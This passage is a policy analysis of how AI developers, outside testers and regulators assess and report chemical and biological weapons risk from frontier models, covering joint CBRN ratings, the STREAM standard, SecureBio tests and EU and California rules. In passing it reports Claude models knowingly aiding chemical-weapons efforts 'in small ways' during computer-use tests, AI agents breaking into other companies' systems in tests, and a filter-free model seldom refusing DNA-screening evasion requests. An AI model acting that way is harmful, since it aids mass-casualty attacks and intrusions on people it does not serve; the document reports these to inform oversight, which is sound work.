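All of this assumes that the developer noticed the model's ability in chemistry. Whether anyone tests the model in chemistry at all matters more than how a framework defines its categories. The eight tests in OpenAI's October addendum would show nothing unusual, and neither would Anthropic's automated weapons tests, which are all biological. The model might score highly on Meta's chemistry questions, but they test knowledge and wouldn't reveal whether it could guide someone through the practical work. In each case, the developer would most likely announce that the model posed no new chemical or biological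 risk.

### Indexes and report cards

Outside organisations could in principle correct for these differences by applying one standard to every developer. Some grade the companies or their documents, and others test the models.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, graded seven developers in the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. It used 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks, and its best overall grade was a C+ for Anthropic. The grades describe how companies manage risk, so they can't be used to rank models by danger. A developer with a dangerous model and thorough reporting can get a better grade than one with a harmless model and poor reporting. Each overall grade also combines far more than a CBRN rating does, so a reader who wants to know about chemical weapons would have to go from the grade to an area, then to an indicator, and then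 to the company's own documents.

*STREAM*, the reporting standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is better suited to comparing weapons tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to recent model reports and finds that developers seldom gave good examples of their test questions or described in detail the conditions under which they ran the model, such as its instructions and tools.

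Those conditions can change the result. Meta gave the Code World Model no introductory instructions in its text-only chemical and biological tests because the model seemed to do best without them. Another company might have used its standard instructions and reported a lower score. If developers described such choices fully, readers could compare their scores with more confidence. But *STREAM* concerns the quality of reporting, so a developer could describe its biological tests well without having run any chemical ones.

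### Independent tests by domain

Independent testers can avoid the problem of mismatched categories by giving different companies' models the same questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has separate question sets for chemistry and biology and compares models with PhD-level experts in each. Readers would need this design to see one domain catching up with the other.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, publishes more detail on individual models but covers only biology. It received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) and delivered the final version on November 13, four days before the model's release. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points more than GPT-6 Astra and far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 took the same test and scored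 similarly, so readers can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on it directly, whatever each company calls its thresholds.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, so refusals don't lower them. That could introduce a smaller error if the questions a model refuses are harder or easier than the ones it answers.

The results also vary within biology. GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse than earlier models on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. A single biology rating would hide these differences. Reporting by domain still combines results, but the results it combines have more in common.

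The most useful finding in SecureBio's report was that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, tested with its separate filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA-order screening. Earlier pre-release versions of OpenAI's models had refused every request under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the result, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused every request throughout. The High rating would have been the same for either version, but an external test in one domain led OpenAI to fix a specific problem.

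SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks refusals over time in models from ten developers. It uses 542 biology prompts in three groups: topics that no general user should get help with, risky research that should be open to verified scientists, and ordinary biology. One score measures how often a model refuses prompts from the first two groups, and another measures how often it answers prompts from the third.

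| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 29 to November 5 | Steady at about 99% | Rose from 37.3% to 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | Fell from 88.5% to about 80% | Stayed at about 97–99% |

SecureBio attributes both changes to the companies' filters. The models had been on the market for weeks, so a system card from release day would not have shown either change. In an earlier test, described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones.

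These figures compare companies fairly, but they measure how willing a model is to help, not how capable it is. A model may refuse nothing and know very little, or refuse almost everything and still be very dangerous if someone gets past its filters. The figures also don't apply to chemistry. A company could block nearly all hazardous biology prompts and have weak filters for chemical ones, which a biology benchmark would not detect.

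Independent testing has therefore gone furthest in biology, the domain that developers already test most. Readers can use it to check a company's claims about biology and compare them with a competitor's. They have much less outside evidence on chemistry, where they need it most, and the reports on GPT-6.2 Astra add none.

### Reasons for the differences

Some variation in categories is reasonable, because each developer has to start from the attacks it considers plausible, and informed people disagree about those. Meta reserves its upper threshold for biological weapons, which fits the larger scale of harm that a contagious agent can cause. Anthropic's CB-2 may work much the same way in practice, because it uses a pandemic as its benchmark.

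OpenAI's decision to drop nuclear and radiological weapons from its risk label is also easy to defend, since a chatbot probably offers little help with them and realistic nuclear tests are hard to write. If OpenAI had kept all four domains in the label, it would have continued to rate nuclear risk with little evidence.

How a company releases a model also matters. Meta's comparison with models that people can already download makes sense for an open release, because an attacker who is denied the new model can use an old one. It would make less sense for a company whose model is well ahead of everything freely available. If both companies had to use the same threshold, their announcements could look comparable even though the decisions behind them were different.

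This defence is stronger for the thresholds, which guide what each company does about its own models, than for the results. Companies that disagree about which attacks are plausible can still report which domains they tested and how the model did. Meta can leave chemical weapons out of CB2 and still publish its chemistry score, as it did for the Code World Model. OpenAI can combine two domains in one rating and still report on each separately.

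## What outside reviewers can check

When a developer announces that a model has not crossed a threshold, an outside reviewer can test the claim only if the developer has published the argument behind it. That argument has five parts:

- the threat model, meaning who the attacker is and what kind of weapon they want
- the test, and why it measures something this attacker needs
- the baseline, such as how human experts do on the same task
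- the result, with some indication of how much it varies
- the reasoning from the result to the conclusion, including which result would have changed it

A reviewer can follow most of the reasoning about Claude Mythos 5.1 and novel biological weapons. For the RNA design test, for example, Anthropic reports a human baseline and a score, and explains why a good score wouldn't be enough to cross the threshold. For novel chemical weapons, the evidence is three chemists' ratings on a five-point scale, and Anthropic draws one conclusion for both domains.

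The argument usually fails at this last step. If a developer publishes only biological results but draws a conclusion about "chemical and biological" risk, a reviewer can't tell whether the developer thinks the biological results are enough to judge chemical risk, has unpublished chemical results, or never considered chemistry separately. A reviewer would need to examine each possibility differently.

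### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard, is meant to give reviewers the information they need. Its eight authors include researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stanford and two organisations that test models, METR and SecureBio. McCaslin and colleagues built it on a checklist that one of them had written for CBRN test reports, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

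The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What a developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, what a score could rule in or out, and an example question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, and how answers were marked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
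| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human scores, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so usually at most 23 apply to one test. Reviewers give 1 point for each criterion a developer meets, 0.5 for partial compliance and 0 otherwise.

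Under the criterion on ruling capabilities in or out, a developer gets half a point for explaining whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a capability. For the full point, it must also give the relevant score ranges, justify them and disclose whether it set them before running the test. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so more testing is needed.

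Reviewers count only what is in the model report. If a benchmark's creators published human scores elsewhere, the developer has to repeat them in the report. The same rule would help with chemical findings inherited from an earlier model, which readers now have to trace through several model cards.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet the standard even if its tests or risk assessments are badly flawed, as long as outsiders have enough information to discover the flaws. So a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

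### Full marks for one domain

A developer could earn every available STREAM point without testing chemistry, for example with a model card that reports five well-documented virology tests. Reviewers mark each test separately, and none of the 28 criteria requires tests in both biology and chemistry.

The interpretation criteria make this easier because a developer may meet them once for all its tests. It can do so with one conclusion about "chemical and biological risk" and one account of the evidence that would have changed it, even if all that evidence would have come from biology.

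Adding a chemistry test could make a card look worse, even though readers would learn more about chemistry. Suppose five biology tests each earn 16 of the 18 points available outside the interpretation group, or 89%. If the developer adds a chemistry test that earns only 9 points, the average across all six tests falls to 82%. McCaslin and colleagues don't propose ranking cards by this average, but someone who wants a simple league table probably would.

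The standard still helps an attentive reader, because a developer gets no credit for describing the threat model unless it specifies the type of attacker, the means of attack and the capability of concern. If every test in a card concerns viruses, the reader can see from these details that no test supports the chemical half of the conclusion.

A larger problem is that the first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's. By this count, STREAM leaves out more than half of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations. It also leaves out expert red-teaming, which provides the only chemical evidence for Mythos 5.1.

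Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the AI industry's own guidance, covers studies with human participants and asks developers to describe participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the model. This advice also applies to red-teaming, but it was written with biology in mind and doesn't mention expertise in chemistry at that point. STREAM includes chemistry but not red-teaming, so neither document fits chemical red-teaming well.

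### Published scores

Three of STREAM's authors applied it to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these three because the reports were among the most detailed at the time.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocol questions | 11 of 20 |
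| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Counting partly met criteria as met, OpenAI's report on the laboratory protocol questions met just over half of the applicable criteria, Anthropic's best-reported test just under half, and Google DeepMind's about a quarter. Combining the best practices from all three reports would have met 16 of 23 criteria, so the developers could have improved their reporting a good deal just by copying each other.

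Of the seven remaining criteria, the most important for testing a threshold claim is whether the developer stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. None of the three developers did. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how the results would combine into a higher rating. Without an explanation of how several biological tests combine, readers also have to guess how a developer combines biology and chemistry results.

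Incomplete reporting can hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59% on a virology test in which models picked one correct answer. When SecureBio tested them on a harder version that required them to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology problem.

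The assessors also graded the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, one of Google DeepMind's benchmarks, as a single test. That is reasonable for judging how well a developer documented its method, but the scores can't show whether the developer reported one domain better than the other.

The scores depend partly on judgement. Two of the three assessors marked most tests independently, then all three discussed the differences and occasionally voted. The assessors also invited the companies to object. All three model reports predate STREAM, so the scores are a baseline for measuring later improvement and don't apply to the 2026 cards.

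### A review from public evidence

Outside reviewers can assess a developer's risk decision using only the system card, as MCNAIR did in its September 2026 review of Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR examined Anthropic's decision on CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed it.

MCNAIR's main criticism was that the decision depended on a few people's judgement. It thought fewer than ten experts might have taken part in the human-run evaluations, and noted that only three had assessed help with chemical weapons. It wanted Anthropic to recruit more experts. It also wanted new automated tests, because slow expert evaluations may become impractical as models improve. It had found no new automated tests for CB-2 since the RNA design test in May.

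A panel of three experts can rule out very little. Suppose one qualified chemist in five could get help from the model good enough to replace a scarce specialist. A random panel of three would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of including no such chemist, compared with about 11% for a panel of ten. Anthropic's conclusion also draws on the chemists' written comments and the model's known weaknesses, but a larger panel would make it much more secure.

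MCNAIR also suspected that the RNA design test understated what the model could do. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the units of text that models process). MCNAIR priced the tokens at about $50 and the participants' time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Those prices alone give a ratio of 6 to 15, so MCNAIR presumably included other costs, such as the processor.

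The exact ratio matters less than the kind of attacker in the threat model. A team with millions of dollars would spend more than $50 on computing, so MCNAIR is right to request results with larger budgets. Better results on this test still wouldn't change the evidence on chemistry.

MCNAIR's strongest criticism was about the lack of outside assessment. Anthropic gave third parties a version similar to the final Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as models acting autonomously. It disclosed no such arrangement for chemical and biological risks, and MCNAIR saw no sign that the company was working towards one for system cards. The criticism seems fair because Anthropic described the CB-2 question as much less clear for Mythos 5, the model's immediate predecessor.

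MCNAIR also gave a single verdict covering both chemistry and biology. It raised the small number of chemists as a weakness, then agreed that the model was below CB-2. Its review supports Anthropic's overall decision but doesn't independently confirm the conclusion about chemical weapons.

### What more access adds

MCNAIR suggested that in future reviews an assessor should, at a minimum, see all the non-public data used for the determination, get answers to follow-up questions and publish its conclusions. It cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of this approach.

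Such access could make a large difference for chemistry. A reviewer could read the individual chemists' comments, find out why one of them gave Mythos 5.1 a 0, and ask whether Anthropic had run chemical tests that it left out of the card. But the reviewer would have to ask about chemistry specifically. In one of its Risk Reports, Anthropic made a single assessment of the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons, so a reviewer who only checked that assessment would also give one verdict for both.

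The value of an outside review also depends on the reviewer's expertise. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's team as spanning virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. SecureBio's approval of a joint rating would therefore be better evidence that the rating is right for biology than for chemistry.

SecureBio's testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is an example of good access within one domain. SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the biological content filters off. The model exceeded all human expert scores on tests of biological knowledge, and its results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. Someone with only the system card could not have made these measurements, but they do not cover chemical risk.

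SecureBio also works for the companies it assesses. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses tests to several developers and has supplied them with datasets for removing dangerous biology from training material. SecureBio discloses whether it received funding for an assessment, refuses funding that depends on the result, and gives developers no control over its research. These are reasonable safeguards, but developers can still influence a review by deciding what it covers. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges that companies often set the scope of testing. If a company limits the scope to biology, even a fully independent reviewer won't find a problem in chemistry.

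Giving outside reviewers access to non-public material can lead to open disagreement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument, made in its February Risk Report, that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had shared additional non-public material, and METR concluded that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still be very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences.

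Anthropic hasn't committed to such reviews for every document. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the company's promise to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of its Risk Reports. A review of a Risk Report may also come too late for someone deciding whether to trust a new model, because the system card comes out first. Constantin reported in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside audit of these reports.

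Even with full access to a developer's evidence, reviewers can miss problems the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, and the company had not considered those platforms when it wrote the February report. A reviewer who checked every document behind the February rating could easily have missed the gap.

When Anthropic later searched the affected conversations, it told a Claude model to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from other sources. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about biology, but as Constantin describes it, the search wasn't designed to find chemical misuse, although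 the risk category covers both.

### How a label travels

Most people learn about these decisions from the press, and a broad label can change their idea of what the developer found. One example is the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Billy Perrigo's TIME article on the release, excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus Raises Bio-Risk Safety Concerns During Evaluation*, began with bioweapons and pandemics. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, spoke about someone trying to make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

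Perrigo then described the protections as suitable for a model that could substantially help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy "chemical, biological or nuclear weapons". This described the policy fairly, but a reader could not learn from that sentence alone that most of the weapons tests in the card were biological.

The broad wording came from Anthropic's report on the protections, which applied the standard to misuse of the model's "CBRN capabilities" as a whole. Anthropic also called the possibility of AI helping individuals with CBRN weapons uncertain and "not yet empirically established". Journalists can easily omit that qualification when they have only one sentence to explain the policy.

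Longterm Wiki's own summary of the TIME article mentioned only biological risk, which is closer to the evidence. But it presented a precautionary decision as a positive finding by saying that Opus 4 had "demonstrated concerning bio-risk capabilities". TIME had reported that Anthropic wasn't certain the model posed severe bioweapon risks.

*How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains OpenAI's "high risk" level only in terms of bioterrorist attacks, although OpenAI uses a single category for biological and chemical weapons. Most of OpenAI's published evidence is biological, so the narrower description may give readers a better idea of the tests, but it omits the chemical risks that OpenAI says it assessed.

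Journalists can report a specific domain when a developer names one. In February 2026, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* named chemical weapons in its opening sentence. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in certain tests where they operated a computer, knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". The company published this in a report on sabotage by AI models, so someone who followed only its chemical and biological risk ratings could have missed it. The finding was about what the models were willing to do and doesn't show how much they could help a capable chemist.

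## What regulators receive and what they need

Regulators can get more information than the published material that journalists and most outside reviewers rely on. Under European Union rules, developers send regulators confidential reports with far more detail than a system card, and the European Commission can fine a company that withholds requested information. But neither the EU rules nor California's law on frontier AI requires a separate result for each weapon domain. Both treat CBRN as one kind of risk, so whether a regulator can distinguish chemical from biological results depends largely on how the developer organised its tests.

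### CBRN in the EU rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, gives these providers four extra duties: to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The article doesn't mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

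The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the details. It is voluntary, and companies can follow it to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, lists four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. CBRN is a single entry, covering attacks and accidents that a model makes possible by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the harm they could do.

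This is broader than the thresholds developers set for themselves. It includes accidents, and it includes radiological and nuclear weapons, for which neither Anthropic's current scaling policy nor OpenAI's 2025 framework has a threshold.

For each of the four risks, a signatory must define measurable "tiers", which are levels of capability that work much like thresholds. At least one must be a tier that the model has not yet reached. A developer can apparently meet this requirement with one set of tiers for CBRN as a whole.

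It is less clear whether tiers for chemical and biological weapons alone would be enough. The Commission could argue that tiers must be "appropriate" to the risk, and that this risk covers four weapon types. A developer could reply that the Code allows less scrutiny where the risk is smaller, and that a language model adds little to the danger of nuclear weapons. The Commission would probably have the better argument, at least for requiring a written explanation, because signatories have to justify why each listed risk is acceptable, and a developer that never mentions two of the four weapon types hasn't done so.

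Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. If the tiers cover CBRN as a group, this forecast can mask differences between weapon domains, as the rating can. A company whose models have already reached a tier because of biology would forecast when a model will reach the next tier, but not when one might reach the first tier in chemistry.

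### What a Model Report contains

Signatories send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time they put a model on the market. It must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the reasoning would fail
- estimates of each risk, with the safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully drawn out
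- all test results relevant to the risks, with an explanation of the tasks, scoring, prompts and human baselines
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from independent evaluators

With a complete report, the AI Office could often work out which weapon domain led to a rating. If chemists had red-teamed the model, the office would receive their results and samples of their exchanges with it. A developer couldn't leave out a relevant chemical result just because its overall conclusion covered CBRN as a whole.

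A developer can report only the tests it ran. Under the Code, it effectively chooses which domains to test when it writes scenarios for how each risk might occur. The scenarios must be "appropriate" in number and detail, which leaves the developer considerable discretion. If one scenario involves a small group trying to make a chemical weapon, the developer must test the model with at least as much skill at getting help from it as that group would have. But if every CBRN scenario involves a virus, the developer may never run a chemical test.

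The Code's rules on evaluators leave a similar gap. Testing teams need relevant knowledge of "the systemic risk", and outside evaluators need significant expertise in it. Because CBRN counts as one systemic risk, a team of virologists could arguably qualify to assess all of it. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is suitable for most evaluations. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for about a week, which may be enough to run existing biology tests but would be very little time to design a chemical one.

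The AI Office may also have to wait for the results. A developer it considers to be acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must contain the justification and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results. For about three weeks after release, the regulator could therefore have the developer's conclusion on CBRN without the evidence for each domain.

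The public is entitled to much less than regulators. Signatories have to publish a summary of the Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary needs to include only a "high-level" description of the results. A single CBRN rating with a paragraph of explanation might well meet that requirement.

### Relying on an earlier model's assessment

The Code allows an argument much like Anthropic's that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than Claude Mythos 5. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk compared with one that has already been fully assessed. It then doesn't need independent external evaluators for that risk. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, but it must justify the comparison in the report.

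To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities. The developer can disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The new model must also have no other known difference that could foreseeably make it more dangerous.

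These conditions require more than a general statement that a model doesn't advance the frontier. But they apply to CBRN as a whole, so a developer could use only biology benchmarks for the risk-specific part. If Anthropic relied on this provision for Opus 5 and included its organic chemistry test, it would have to explain why the model's small lead over Mythos 5 was negligible or immaterial. If it left the test out, the AI Office might not notice the lead.

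Under the Code, the reference model must have been through the full process itself, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared, so a developer can't keep comparing each new model with the last one it exempted. This is an advantage over the informal comparisons in system cards, but it would help with chemistry only if the reference model's full assessment included chemical tests.

### The Commission's powers and its first requests

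The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the AI Office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code.

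*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents a provider has drawn up and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also prompt a request. The Commission could therefore request a developer's chemical results, but only if someone thought to ask for them.

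The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions on safety and security, covering outside evaluations and how models are monitored after release, and another on copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations. Neither account mentions a question about CBRN.

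Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later explained some of these priorities in an interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She said current risks were mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a more serious future risk. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said the safety group included about 10 companies and that the Commission had also sent them guidance on how external evaluations should work.

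Starting with cybersecurity was reasonable because AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests that summer. The requests could still produce useful information about CBRN, because a developer describing its outside evaluators might reveal that all of them were biologists. The Commission may also have information from outside the formal requests. Virkkunen said it had left some developers out of the requests because it had already been in close dialogue with them.

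The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives providers more time to comply for older models. For models put on the market before August 2, 2025, including Claude Opus 4, the deadline is August 2, 2027.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" partly by the size of the harm. To meet the definition, a frontier model must foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. One way it could do so is by giving expert-level help with creating or releasing "a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon".

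The "or" in California's definition means that one domain is enough. Its harm thresholds are also low enough to cover domains that developers' higher thresholds barely reach. A chemical attack that seriously injured 51 people would meet California's test but fall far short of the pandemic benchmark in Anthropic's CB-2. A radiological attack that killed nobody could also meet California's test if contamination caused $1 billion in damage.

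The definition excludes risk from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion probably affects the domains differently. Much of chemistry and biology is in the open literature, so a developer could argue that a model's textbook answers don't count. The argument would be weaker if the model gave tailored help with a laboratory problem, because no public source contains that exchange.

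The law requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework describing their thresholds, which they choose themselves. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to sort the results by weapon type.

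A developer can include these summaries in a system card, so the cards that researchers and journalists read may also be legal disclosures. A card with one conclusion about "chemical and biological" risk could satisfy the summary requirement, even if the developer ran no chemical tests.

The act bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. O'Melveny, another law firm, says the state's Attorney General enforces the act and that the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The ban on misleading statements would be hard to use against a joint rating. A developer that openly says it did no chemical red-teaming has hardly misled anyone, and the law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban would be more useful against a company that claimed to have tested all four domains when it had tested one.

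California's Office of Emergency Services receives two kinds of confidential report, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and large developers must also send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Neither report has to name a weapon domain, although a description of an incident probably would.

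Under the law, an event involving weapons is a critical safety incident only if harm has already occurred or the event also fits another listed category, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Reaching a threshold doesn't qualify on its own. The office can therefore expect a report within 15 days if a model contributes to a deadly chemical attack, but not if a test only shows that the model could contribute to one.

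From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York, Illinois and the published record

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also put all four weapon types in one clause, but it set the minimum harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that the bill had a narrower standard of liability, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The governor signed the bill after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

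Illinois' SB 315 adds audits, which could help a good deal if auditors have to check which domains a developer tested. If they only check whether the developer followed its own framework, a company with one joint threshold could pass without anyone checking whether it tested for chemical weapons risks.

The public can see little of what developers file with regulators. Developers submit Model Reports to the AI Office through a secure platform, and the summaries they send to California about internal use are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders can read only the frameworks and system cards.

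In its September card, Anthropic applied its CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds under its legal compliance framework too. These thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, while the California and EU rules also name radiological and nuclear weapons. To cover the full legal category, Anthropic would need separate provisions for those two domains, even if the provisions only explained why it considered the risk small.

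### Who handles which domain

AI regulators receive reports that treat CBRN risk as one category, but most of the government bodies that know how to respond specialise in particular weapon domains. In the United States, the Department of Energy and its National Nuclear Security Administration have expertise in nuclear weapons, including the classified knowledge needed to judge a realistic test. They also help respond to radiological emergencies.

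The Department of Health and Human Services prepares vaccines, drugs and other medical countermeasures. It and the Department of Agriculture regulate laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. The Department of Homeland Security works across all four domains, but it too has separate programmes, such as those for biological and chemical detectors.

Responsibility for chemical weapons is less clearly assigned to one department. The Commerce Department collects the declarations that American companies must file under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while other departments handle emergency planning and medical treatment. Commerce also contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal centre for testing AI models. When the department gave CAISI its current name in 2025, it listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as areas of focus.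 CAISI works with developers through voluntary agreements.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests chemistry and biology separately, so it is well placed to notice a difference between them. It also depends on voluntary access. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter noted that the institute had recruited leading specialists despite having no regulation to enforce.

International law divides the domains too:

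- The Chemical Weapons Convention has its own organisation in The Hague, which inspects chemical facilities.
- The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit and no inspectors.
- The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states don't divert nuclear material from civilian use, mainly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Radiological weapons have no equivalent treaty of their own.

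Toxins fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, so even a clear statement that a model had reached a "biological" threshold might concern both. These treaties bind states, and AI developers don't report to the bodies that administer them. A government that wanted to raise a finding internationally would first have to know which type of weapon it concerned.

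### A filing with one sentence on CBRN

Suppose a developer files a report that discloses only two things about weapons, that the model has reached the company's CBRN threshold and that the company has applied the corresponding safeguards. If one domain is enough to reach the threshold, the model could have reached it in any of 15 combinations of the four domains, from chemistry alone to all four.

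| Authority | What it could do at once | What it would have to ask | Could it compel an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Treat the Model Report as incomplete and demand the rest | Which tests did you run in each domain, and what were the results? | Yes |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Record the statement and check whether anyone has reported an incident | Which domain, and does the risk arise from internal use? | Not under the act's reporting rules |
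| US energy department and its nuclear agency | Very little | Did anyone test nuclear or radiological capabilities, and who judged the results? | Not through a general AI filing law |
| US health department | Review its general plans | Does the result concern a pathogen, a toxin or another chemical, and is the threat known or novel? | Not through a general AI filing law |
| US homeland security department | Alert its specialists in all four domains | Which detectors and response plans should we check? | Not through a general AI filing law |
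| CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute | Offer to test the model | Which domain should we test first, and may we have a version without safeguards? | No |

The sentence is somewhat useful to an AI regulator because it shows that the developer should have stronger safeguards in place, and the AI Office could check whether it does. For the other authorities, it is closer to a warning that some unspecified danger has increased.

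Officials would respond very differently depending on the domain. For a biological risk, health officials might review vaccines and talk to companies that make DNA to order. For a chemical risk, they would be more interested in antidotes, while other officials looked at the sale of controlled ingredients. Only staff with security clearances could properly discuss a nuclear result.

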